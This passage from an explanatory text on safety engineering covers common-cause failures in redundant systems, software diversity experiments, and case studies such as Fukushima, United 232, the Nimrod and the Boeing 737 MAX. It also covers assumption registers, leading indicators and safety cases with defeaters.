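| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | one in a billion | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | one in a trillion | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

When c is 0.1, adding a third unit lowers the risk by less than 1%, whereas halving c would nearly halve it. An engineer who already has two units should usually spend any further money on separating them or making them different.

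The model is crude because a real event might disable only two of three units, and c is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. Watson and Edwards (1979) examined the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* and found that analysts generally had trouble assessing how much such failures reduce reliability. A designer can still try several values of c to see how much a safety claim depends on it.

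### Identical or different units

Identical units are cheaper to buy and maintain, and they protect well against random wear but not against a mistake in their shared design. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight because its guidance software produced a number too large for the system to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down too.

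Programs do not wear out, and a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first, so it is almost useless against them. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this problem by having separate programmers write several versions from one specification. The versions run together, and a majority vote decides the output. Proponents of the method expected the versions to fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested this.

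Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated inputs and compared their output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

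The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value.

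Shared teaching does not seem to explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. One Virginia program and one California program failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they had failed independently. Some faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

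The results also give a rough value for c. Averaged over every possible pair, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while a single version failed on about 700. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a c of about 0.02. This value is small, but the joint failure rate is still more than 30 times what independence predicts.

#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They considered the programs small, the testing inadequate and the students' working methods casual, and they believed that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

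In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates, and that the 200 test cases were in addition to the students' own testing. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares outputs, and programs with different faults can fail on the same input. The UCLA team had used only 1,000 inputs and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, never tested for independence.

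A larger study led by NASA supports them. It used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and again the versions did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code differ from professionals building an aircraft system, though all the university studies had that weakness. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. In their experiment, a single version failed at an average rate of 0.0007 and a group of three at 0.00004, so diversity reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been several hundred. Engineers can therefore reasonably use diverse software, but they should not calculate its reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

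#### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into mathematics. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

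P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any other case, independent work leads to failures that are not independent.

Suppose 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the remaining 1% makes one program in ten fail. Then a single program fails with probability p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. This matches the joint failure rate in the common-cause example with a c of 0.1, although nobody copied anything and no outside event affected both programs. A third program would help more here than in that model, since all three fail together with probability 0.00001.

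Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case in which single versions fail on about one input in 5,000. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, the wrong answers will tend to outvote the correct one, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. The same reasoning applies outside software, for example to an AI model with several filters that can all be defeated by the same unusual request.

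N-version programming used to cost about N times as much as writing one program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made code cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. Versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, so anyone who tries this should measure how often the versions fail together.

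#### Different ways of doing the job

Designers can increase diversity by giving each unit a different source of information. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning. Downer notes that even such units share an environment, so strong buffeting or moisture could damage several of them. Their designers may also share assumptions about what conditions are normal. Engines from two manufacturers will both be at risk if each team designed for birds under 4 pounds and the aircraft flies into 20-pound swans.

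Diversity complicates maintenance, because a plant with two makes of pump needs two sets of spare parts and mechanics who have learned both. Diversity is most worthwhile where a design error is plausible and wear is not the main danger.

### Running or on standby

Operators notice quickly when a running unit fails. But units that run side by side also age together, and if one stops, the others have to take its load when they may be close to failing too. A standby unit avoids most of this wear, but moisture or vibration can still damage it, and it may have been faulty when it arrived. These faults stay hidden until someone tests the unit or needs it.

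If hidden faults appear at a steady rate λ and workers test the unit at intervals of T, the unit is broken for a fraction of the time of roughly

λ × T ÷ 2

A standby pump that develops one hidden fault every ten years is out of action about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4% if it is tested monthly. The test has to cover everything the pump would do in an emergency, because starting it for a minute will not reveal a blocked pipe further along.

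In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its valve relied mainly on one of two slides, and the other could fail without anyone noticing. The aircraft could then fly for long periods with no backup. A common remedy is to alternate between units so that each is used regularly. Testing them on different days also helps, because a technician who makes the same mistake on both in one afternoon can disable the whole system.

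### Separating units in space, power and staff

Todinov points out in *Improving Reliability and Reducing Risk by Separation* that general methods such as separation are particularly useful for new designs because they do not normally depend on failure data or detailed knowledge of how a part fails. For example, a wall between two pumps protects one from a fire in the other, whatever started the fire.

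#### United 232

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The two wing engines still had ample thrust, but the pilots relied on three hydraulic systems to move the rudder and other control surfaces, and engine fragments cut the lines of all three.

The hydraulics were highly redundant on paper. Downer describes backup pumps, backup fluid reservoirs and differently designed power sources for each system. Engineers had judged the loss of all three systems so plainly impossible that crews had no training for it. Yet lines from all three ran through the tail, close to the engine. The crew kept some control by varying the thrust of the wing engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The manufacturer later added a valve to keep fluid in one system if the tail suffered similar damage.

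A reviewer could have found that the three systems shared a location by drawing a circle around each part that stores a lot of energy and listing what lies inside it. This would not have required foreseeing how the engine would break.

#### Fukushima Daiichi

The backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had the same weakness on a larger scale. The original designers allowed for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, and the operator, TEPCO, raised that figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. Four of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 4, stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Within an hour a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 to 15 metres above sea level.

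Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators could still supply power afterwards, and three reactors melted down. The working generator stood on higher ground and had an air-cooled engine, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two others were also air-cooled and stayed above the water, but the water ruined the switchgear in the basement below them. The designers had varied the generators but not the equipment that connected them to the plant.

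Suppose each of 12 generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all 12 would be one in 10²⁴, but that number has no practical meaning here because one wave can flood almost all of them. If a wave above 10 metres reaches the site once in 1,000 years, the yearly chance of losing almost all the generators is about one in 1,000, however many there are. In 2008 TEPCO's analysts calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. A few generators on a hill, with their own switchgear, would have protected the plant even if the managers were right to doubt the calculation.

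#### Shared staff and supplies

Maintenance can cause machines to fail together even when they have no physical connection. The three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 failed in flight after the same staff had serviced them and left the same seals out of their oil lines. Airlines can prevent this by giving the engines to different mechanics or servicing them on different dates. A shared supply can also cause machines to fail together. In 2001 a leak near one engine of an Airbus A330 drained the fuel for both, and the pilots had to glide to the Azores.

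### How backups can make a system less safe

Each additional unit can also start an accident. Downer gives an example with deliberately terrible engines, each of which has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and otherwise the aircraft can fly on a single engine. Each engine then has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of failing quietly. For n engines the chance of disaster is

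(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.09ⁿ

With two engines this is 2.8%, and with four it is 3.9%. The extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all thrust but nearly double the danger of an explosion. Boeing used the same argument, with very different numbers, to defend giving its 777 two engines.

Backups also need equipment to detect a failure and switch over, and that equipment may not work as intended. According to Downer, a Boeing 777 pitched upwards near Perth in 2005 because its designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would give no voltage, but the one that failed gave a high voltage. The equipment that manages the backups often has no backup itself, because a second system would need a third to choose between them, so designers can only keep it simple and test it thoroughly.

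People complicate the calculation further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards might reduce security. Extra people and parts make a system more complex and create new ways for a single cause to make the whole system fail. A new guard, for example, might be working for the attackers. People may also *shirk*, doing less because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. Managers who feel protected may take more risks in running the system, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

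Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much the shirking argument depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one success is enough, two guards at 60% each have a combined effectiveness of 84%. Five guards at 15% each reach only 56%, and six reach zero. But if each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards reach about 92%, and combined effectiveness declines only slowly as more are added.

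Neither Bunn nor Sagan had data to choose between these curves. Bunn thought the collapse at six guards was implausible because many facilities employ large forces. He added that people in a larger force can work in pairs, so that no traitor is alone with anything critical, and that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. But he also cited interviews at American plants suggesting that hurried expansion had led to tired guards and weaker background checks. He proposed using mock attacks to measure the effect of guard numbers. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them, though a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions.

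Sagan's argument is a good reason to check how people respond to a backup, but not to avoid backups. Shirking is fairly easy to reduce. Two engineers who check a calculation should work without seeing each other's answers, and each should sign for the result. If the second engineer merely looks over a page that the first has approved, the second check may add little.

### Keeping the lifeboats

Designers can also overcompensate by removing one safeguard because another has improved. The owners of the Titanic trusted its watertight compartments and provided too few lifeboats. Hansson concludes that improving an early barrier does not justify reducing a later one.

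Hansson tests this with an imaginary ship that seems unsinkable. In a risk analysis, its chance of sinking is extremely low, and in a cost-benefit analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. The money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation might be wrong, and having no lifeboats would then be disastrous.

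A later barrier is most worth keeping when it works for reasons unconnected with the earlier ones. Lifeboats, for example, are useful after a collision, a fire or a mistake in the analysis of the hull. An economist could object that every calculation might be wrong, so a designer who always adds another barrier will never finish. That objection has some force against a tenth barrier of the same kind, but much less against lifeboats. The economist's figure of a billion dollars per life also depends on the estimated probability of sinking, which is itself in doubt. If the true probability is a thousand times higher, the cost falls to about a million dollars per life. A designer who wants to remove a later barrier should therefore have to justify the decision without relying on the estimate of how well the earlier ones work.

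### Whether anyone can prove independence

Downer doubts that anyone can prove independence to the standard regulators want. Engineers multiply the failure probabilities of separate units because nobody can test for a billion hours, but testing two units together to count joint failures would take just as long. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion hours, an engineer needs about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years of testing on a thousand rigs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion for separately written programs and find the non-experimental arguments for independence too weak to replace such tests.

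Designers usually argue that backups will not fail together because the units are different or well separated. Downer replies that somebody has to decide which differences matter. Two units with different wiring, for example, can still both depend on electricity. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators interpreted an identically worded rule on separating backup wiring differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring for Europe.

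Defenders of redundancy can point to aviation's record. Engines fail every year, and the aircraft nearly always lands safely on those that remain. Airlines have recently had about one fatal accident for every several million flights, a rate that would be hard to imagine without backups. Downer accepts that redundancy and diversity make systems safer, but disputes the numbers people attach to them.

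The record cannot settle that disagreement, because it reflects training, inspection and the investigation of past accidents as well as redundancy. It is also too short to confirm the claimed failure rates. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours without losing all its hydraulics, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate of such losses is below about 30 in a billion hours. And the record covers only conditions that aircraft have already met. Until June 1982, pilots learned to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. That month, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after it had descended out of the cloud.

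The evidence supports installing backups and distrusting very small estimates of the probability that a system and its backups will all fail together. An engineer who cannot prove that the failures are independent can still look for ways they might be linked.

### A checklist for testing a claim of independence

A reviewer can work through these steps with the system's designers and maintainers. They should separate each shared item they find or explain in writing why it can stay shared.

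1. State what each unit must do, how many must work, and for how long.
2. List what the units share: location, power, cooling, fuel, software, specification, supplier, sensors and maintenance staff. Include the switchgear and pipes that connect them.
3. Walk along the real cables and pipes. Drawings may show three separate lines that pass through one hole in a wall.
4. For each part that could burn, burst or fly apart, mark what it could hit. Do the same for flood water, smoke and loss of ventilation.
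5. Assume that the worst flood, storm or load in the design is too low, and find the level at which the last backup fails.
6. Recalculate the joint failure probability with a c of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. If the safety claim holds only for the smallest value, ask for the evidence behind it.
7. If the units are diverse, give them the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together.
8. Find the equipment or person that decides when to switch to the backup, and make it fail in several ways, including by giving a plausible wrong answer.
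9. Check when someone last tested each standby unit under full load, and whether the same person tested them all.
10. Ask operators and managers what they have stopped doing, or now do more boldly, because the backup exists.

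## Recording assumptions and watching for signs that they are false

A reviewer who has checked that two backups are independent is relying on assumptions, for example that no cable for one runs through the other's room. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or become wrong years later when a contractor moves a cable. An *assumption register* is a written list of the assumptions a plan depends on, each with an owner and a sign that would show it to be false. Planners call an observable sign named in advance a *signpost*.

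An entry for the cables might look like this:

- **Assumption:** the cables for pumps A and B never share a room.
- **Evidence:** an engineer walked both routes in March.
- **Signpost:** a work order that moves either cable.
- **Check:** the maintenance planner, who owns the entry, reads new work orders every Monday.
- **Response:** the planner stops the job until an engineer has walked the new route.

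### Finding assumptions that nobody has stated

The best-known procedure comes from RAND, an American research institute, which developed it to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. American military doctrine separates assumptions from facts, which it defines as information known to be true (Marshall, 2011, *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*). Dewar and colleagues deliberately ignore that distinction because people easily mistake a judgement for a fact. For instance, a precise count of an enemy's tanks looks like a fact, but somebody worked it out from indirect measurements.

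To find an unstated assumption, the planner picks a choice in the plan that involves giving something up and asks what would have to be true for it to be right. If an army decides to stress attack over defence, its planners must believe something about future wars that favours attack. A promise to train excellent soldiers is less revealing, since no army would plan to train bad ones. The planner also looks for problems the plan fails to discuss. The Army doctrine that RAND studied relied on long-range weapons and did not discuss what to do if they proved ineffective, so its writers were assuming the weapons would work.

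Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind that doctrine by reading the documents and interviewing the people who wrote them. The writers had stated 15 and left eight unstated. In the sample that RAND published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. The researchers found few assumptions in a list of equipment that the Army would buy if money were no object, because the list covered almost anything that could happen and so involved no hard choices.

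RAND calls an assumption important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but this assumption was unimportant because the Army would have kept the same plan if it had to fight alone. In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". He suggests showing outsiders a list and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because they will often add one that seemed too obvious to write down. He also advises organisations to re-examine plans that are succeeding, because people forget the original assumptions once a plan becomes routine.

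Planners leave some assumptions unstated because stating them would be awkward. The Army's planners, for example, took for granted that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. RAND recommends reviewing such assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary.

### Picking the vulnerable ones and setting signposts

The second step is to ask which important assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues want planners to consider what could happen, not just what they expect. They give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who made the first digital watch but dismissed it as having little relevance to their trade.

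In a study for the Army, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing what the Army should now be like. Someone who asks whether the United States is still the world's policeman, for example, thinks that it might not be. The researchers compared the questions with their list of assumptions and chose four vulnerable assumptions to study in detail.

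The third step is to set signposts. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. One of the Army's vulnerable assumptions was that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. A single United Nations peacekeeping mission would be weak evidence against this, and even several might not be conclusive. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand how many missions would be enough. They also need someone to watch for them, which may mean asking another organisation.

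A clearer example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which around 1980 was considering an expensive platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that prices could drop sharply if relations improved and Europe abandoned the limit. They named several people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for any of them to gain power.

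Planners who follow RAND's procedure consider one failed assumption at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible combinations, which is too many to study. But a single cause can make several assumptions fail together, just as it can disable several backups. A recession, for example, might reduce a plant's maintenance budget, drive away its experienced staff and bankrupt its supplier. Dewar and colleagues allow planners to study a combination when there is a clear reason to, and a shared cause is a good reason.

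### Shaping, hedging and deciding when to act

The last two steps are to choose *shaping actions*, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, a driver with an unreliable car has to reach a restaurant on Friday. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Shell used both kinds of action in its oil business. It developed a cleaner petrol that it hoped to sell at a higher price even if oil became cheap, and it refused to buy oil fields at the high prices of the time. When prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

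To find hedges, planners imagine in some detail a world in which the assumption has failed, and then plan for it. This takes more work than the other steps. The preparations can also backfire if other people see them. For example, someone who faces a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack.

No organisation can take every action immediately. Planners can decide which actions to postpone by comparing how much warning the signpost will give with how long the action takes. If the warning is long enough, they can wait for the signpost. If there will be no warning, they can wait only if the action would still help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

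The tsunami at Fukushima shows why the choice of signpost matters. The earthquake gave less than an hour's warning, which is too little time to move a generator uphill. But the operator's analysts' 2008 wave calculation gave almost three years' warning. If managers had agreed beforehand to raise some of the generators after any credible estimate of a wave higher than the site, they would probably have had time to do so.

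The evidence that Assumption-Based Planning works consists mostly of anecdotes from people who developed or used it. Dewar describes a manufacturer that had made its plans on the unstated assumption that the 1990s economic boom would continue. RAND pointed out the assumption in late 2000, shortly before the downturn, and the company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, but still not fully prepared. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

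### Leveson's leading indicators

Safety engineers face a similar problem when designers hand a system over to the people who will run it. Nancy Leveson adapted RAND's method to this problem. Her paper *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak.

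Leveson finds these assumptions by treating safety as a problem of control. The analyst writes down a condition that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and lists the people and devices that maintain it. For each of their actions, the analyst asks what would happen if they omitted it, took it when it was unsafe or at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Each answer points to an assumption the designers made.

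Leveson documented the assumptions behind TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that two aircraft would never approach each other at more than 1,200 knots, because airliners fly at up to 600 knots. They expected no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and they assumed that every aircraft would have a working transponder, because TCAS can't detect aircraft without one. Drones or faster aircraft could make these assumptions false without any change to TCAS.

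The designers also made assumptions about people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. The system's safety depended on two controllers being on duty, pilots following TCAS when instructions conflicted, and airlines training them to do so. The Swiss control centre had for some time been leaving one controller in charge at night. The airline involved had long failed to train its pilots to put TCAS first, and apparently nobody was checking that it did. Checks of the staff rota and the training syllabus could have revealed both problems before the crash.

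For each indicator, Leveson records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. She recommends writing the action plan beforehand, because people under pressure tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. The person who checks may also need to be independent of the project's managers. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions. Engineers might start to bypass it if approvals took too long, so Leveson proposes tracking the approval time and investigating any significant rise.

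Organisations can also collect too many indicators. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Shuttle before the Columbia accident, and Leveson considers that none helped to predict it. Her analysis of the new authority identified 250 risks, but NASA could deal with most of them through design and planning instead of continual monitoring. At a drinking-water plant, researchers using a related method identified 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the operators. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to adopt. The trial is good evidence that the method finds signs people have missed, but only weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

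Leveson's most disputable advice is to ask only whether an assumption could fail during the system's life, not how likely it is to fail. She argues that engineers often dismiss hazards because of bad estimates. Boeing, for example, assumed one battery failure per 10 million flight hours on its 787, or about 0.005 failures in the first 52,000 hours, but two occurred in that time. However, almost anything is possible, and Leveson herself judges likelihood when she sets aside a meteorite hitting an aircraft as too implausible to plan for. A sensible compromise is to record any assumption that could plausibly fail and to spend the most effort on those whose failure would do the most harm.

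### Safety cases and defeaters

A register lists assumptions but does not show how they combine to support a decision. Engineers can show this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulations first required safety cases in 1984, for sites with major industrial hazards, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have since adopted them.

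A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the standby pump will cool the plant for 24 hours after a power cut". The *evidence* consists of test results, records and analyses, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones, which for the pump might be that it will start, that it has fuel for 24 hours and that its pipes are clear.

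*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one wherever possible. The three claims about the pump do this only if the pump needs nothing else, so the engineer has to add that as a fourth claim and find evidence for it. An unknown risk would make this fourth claim false. Writing the claim down will not reveal the risk, but it shows reviewers where to look. For example, a reviewer might point out that the pump's own engine needs cooling, which would show that the list was incomplete.

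A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the evidence fails to establish the claim, for example that technicians tested the pump for only one minute. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a record that an identical pump overheated after six hours. The team must show that the defeater is mistaken or change the system or argument to remove it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a defeater the team does not resolve may remain as a residual doubt, which someone must openly accept before the system goes into use.

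To find undercutting defeaters, engineers can ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common measure of this. For evidence e and claim c,

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose a pump that can run for 24 hours passes a one-minute test 99% of the time, and a pump that can't passes it 90% of the time. The weight of a pass is 0.09 ÷ 1.89, or about 0.05, so the test is almost worthless as evidence that the pump can run for 24 hours. For a 24-hour test at full load, the two figures might be 95% and 5%, which gives a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are usually enough.

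#### The Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may notice the evidence for their view and overlook the rest, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use by regulators. The standard example is the loss of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, and QinetiQ had an independent role, according to a summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case took nearly four years,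 was finished in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The safety case missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the work into a paperwork exercise. That record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review traced the accident partly to three design flaws, which dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had been flying with all three for only about 12 years.

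Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people building a case in support of a system are naturally prone to confirmation bias. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually come in late and only occasionally. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the team to search for defeaters throughout, compare each claim with its opposite, and construct a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. They also want the safety case to record the search and its results, much as engineers already keep a log of hazards.

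This would have made the Nimrod team's omissions easier to see. A reviewer could have asked for the countercase, and to write one the team would have had to look for places where fuel could meet a hot surface. But people who believe an aircraft is "safe anyway" can invent weak defeaters and dismiss them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a team that wants to finish can decide it has enough. The reply to Leveson is therefore convincing only if the people who write the countercase would gain something by succeeding, or at least lose nothing.

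### The Boeing 737 MAX as an assumption register

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong. The register below is an illustration based on the assumptions and evidence that official investigators later described, not a record that Boeing kept.

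| Assumption | Evidence at the time | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots will recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds | Federal guidance on pilots' reactions, and simulator tests without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off | A crew takes longer, in a simulator or in flight |
| MCAS can rely on one sensor at a time | A safety assessment that rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, since pilots would correct it | The aircraft's two sensors disagree |
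| Pilots don't need to know about MCAS | An existing procedure for unwanted movements of the tail | A crew meets MCAS and can't tell what is happening |

The second assumption depended on the first. If Boeing had expected pilots to respond too slowly, it would have had to rate a false activation as catastrophic, and a design that let one faulty sensor cause it would have been unacceptable. The simulator tests also had little weight in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, because a pilot who would struggle amid several alarms might do well in a test without them.

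Signs that the first two assumptions were false appeared, or should have appeared, before any crash. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, according to the US House of Representatives' transportation committee. Boeing had also intended every MAX to warn pilots when its sensors disagreed, but on most aircraft the warning did not work because the software made it depend on an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the repair.

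The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, was a much clearer sign. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. They struggled for several minutes and survived with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Within two days, two crews had failed to respond as quickly as Boeing had assumed.

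Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by reminding pilots of the existing procedure, so they still depended on pilots to correct the fault. In December the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House committee reported that the FAA had reached even this figure by assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed. Its crew had switched off the motor that MCAS used, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand.

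Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms triggered by a failed sensor, and asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider this. The House committee also blamed commercial pressure and said that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA.

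The assumption was about how ordinary crews would respond to the fault, and two of the three crews that encountered it in service crashed. American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report on the second crash paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes. Those mistakes may matter for pilot training, but they don't justify the assumption.

A register could have included a response to the first signpost, such as grounding the MAX if any crew failed to correct a false activation in time. Officials would have had good reasons to hesitate, since grounding a fleet is expensive and the cause of a crash is often unclear for weeks. They could still have overridden the agreed response, but they would have had to explain why it was safe to keep flying after an assumption had failed, and reminding pilots of the procedure would have been a poor justification.

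### How registers fail

A team that fills in its register after the decision will tend to list assumptions it can defend. The Nimrod team had this problem because its members already believed the aircraft was safe. The best time to review the assumptions is after the planners have made their hard choices but before the organisation commits itself. RAND's advice to examine nearly finished plans is consistent with this, because a plan can be complete before anyone has approved it. A reviewer can ask for the date of each entry and for an example of a change the team made because of an entry. If the team can't give an example, the register has probably had no effect.

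Signposts are of little use if nobody has to act on them. The chemical plant at Bhopal in India released a deadly gas in 1984. Leveson recounts that an audit two years earlier had reported leaking valves, faulty gauges and inadequate safety devices, but the plant's owner, Union Carbide, did not make sure that anyone fixed them. People can also change a signpost to avoid responding to it. When managers at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money, the temperature at which the alarm would sound was also raised. The owner of a register entry should therefore need someone else's approval to change a threshold.

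Finally, an assumption may be too vague to be proved false. If the assumption is "Workers will follow safety procedures", a manager can dismiss any lapse as an exception. Workers at Bhopal cleaned filters without first inserting the metal plates that should have sealed off the pipe. A testable entry would say that workers insert a plate before every cleaning, that an inspector makes unannounced checks on ten cleanings a month, and that cleaning stops if anyone omits a plate.

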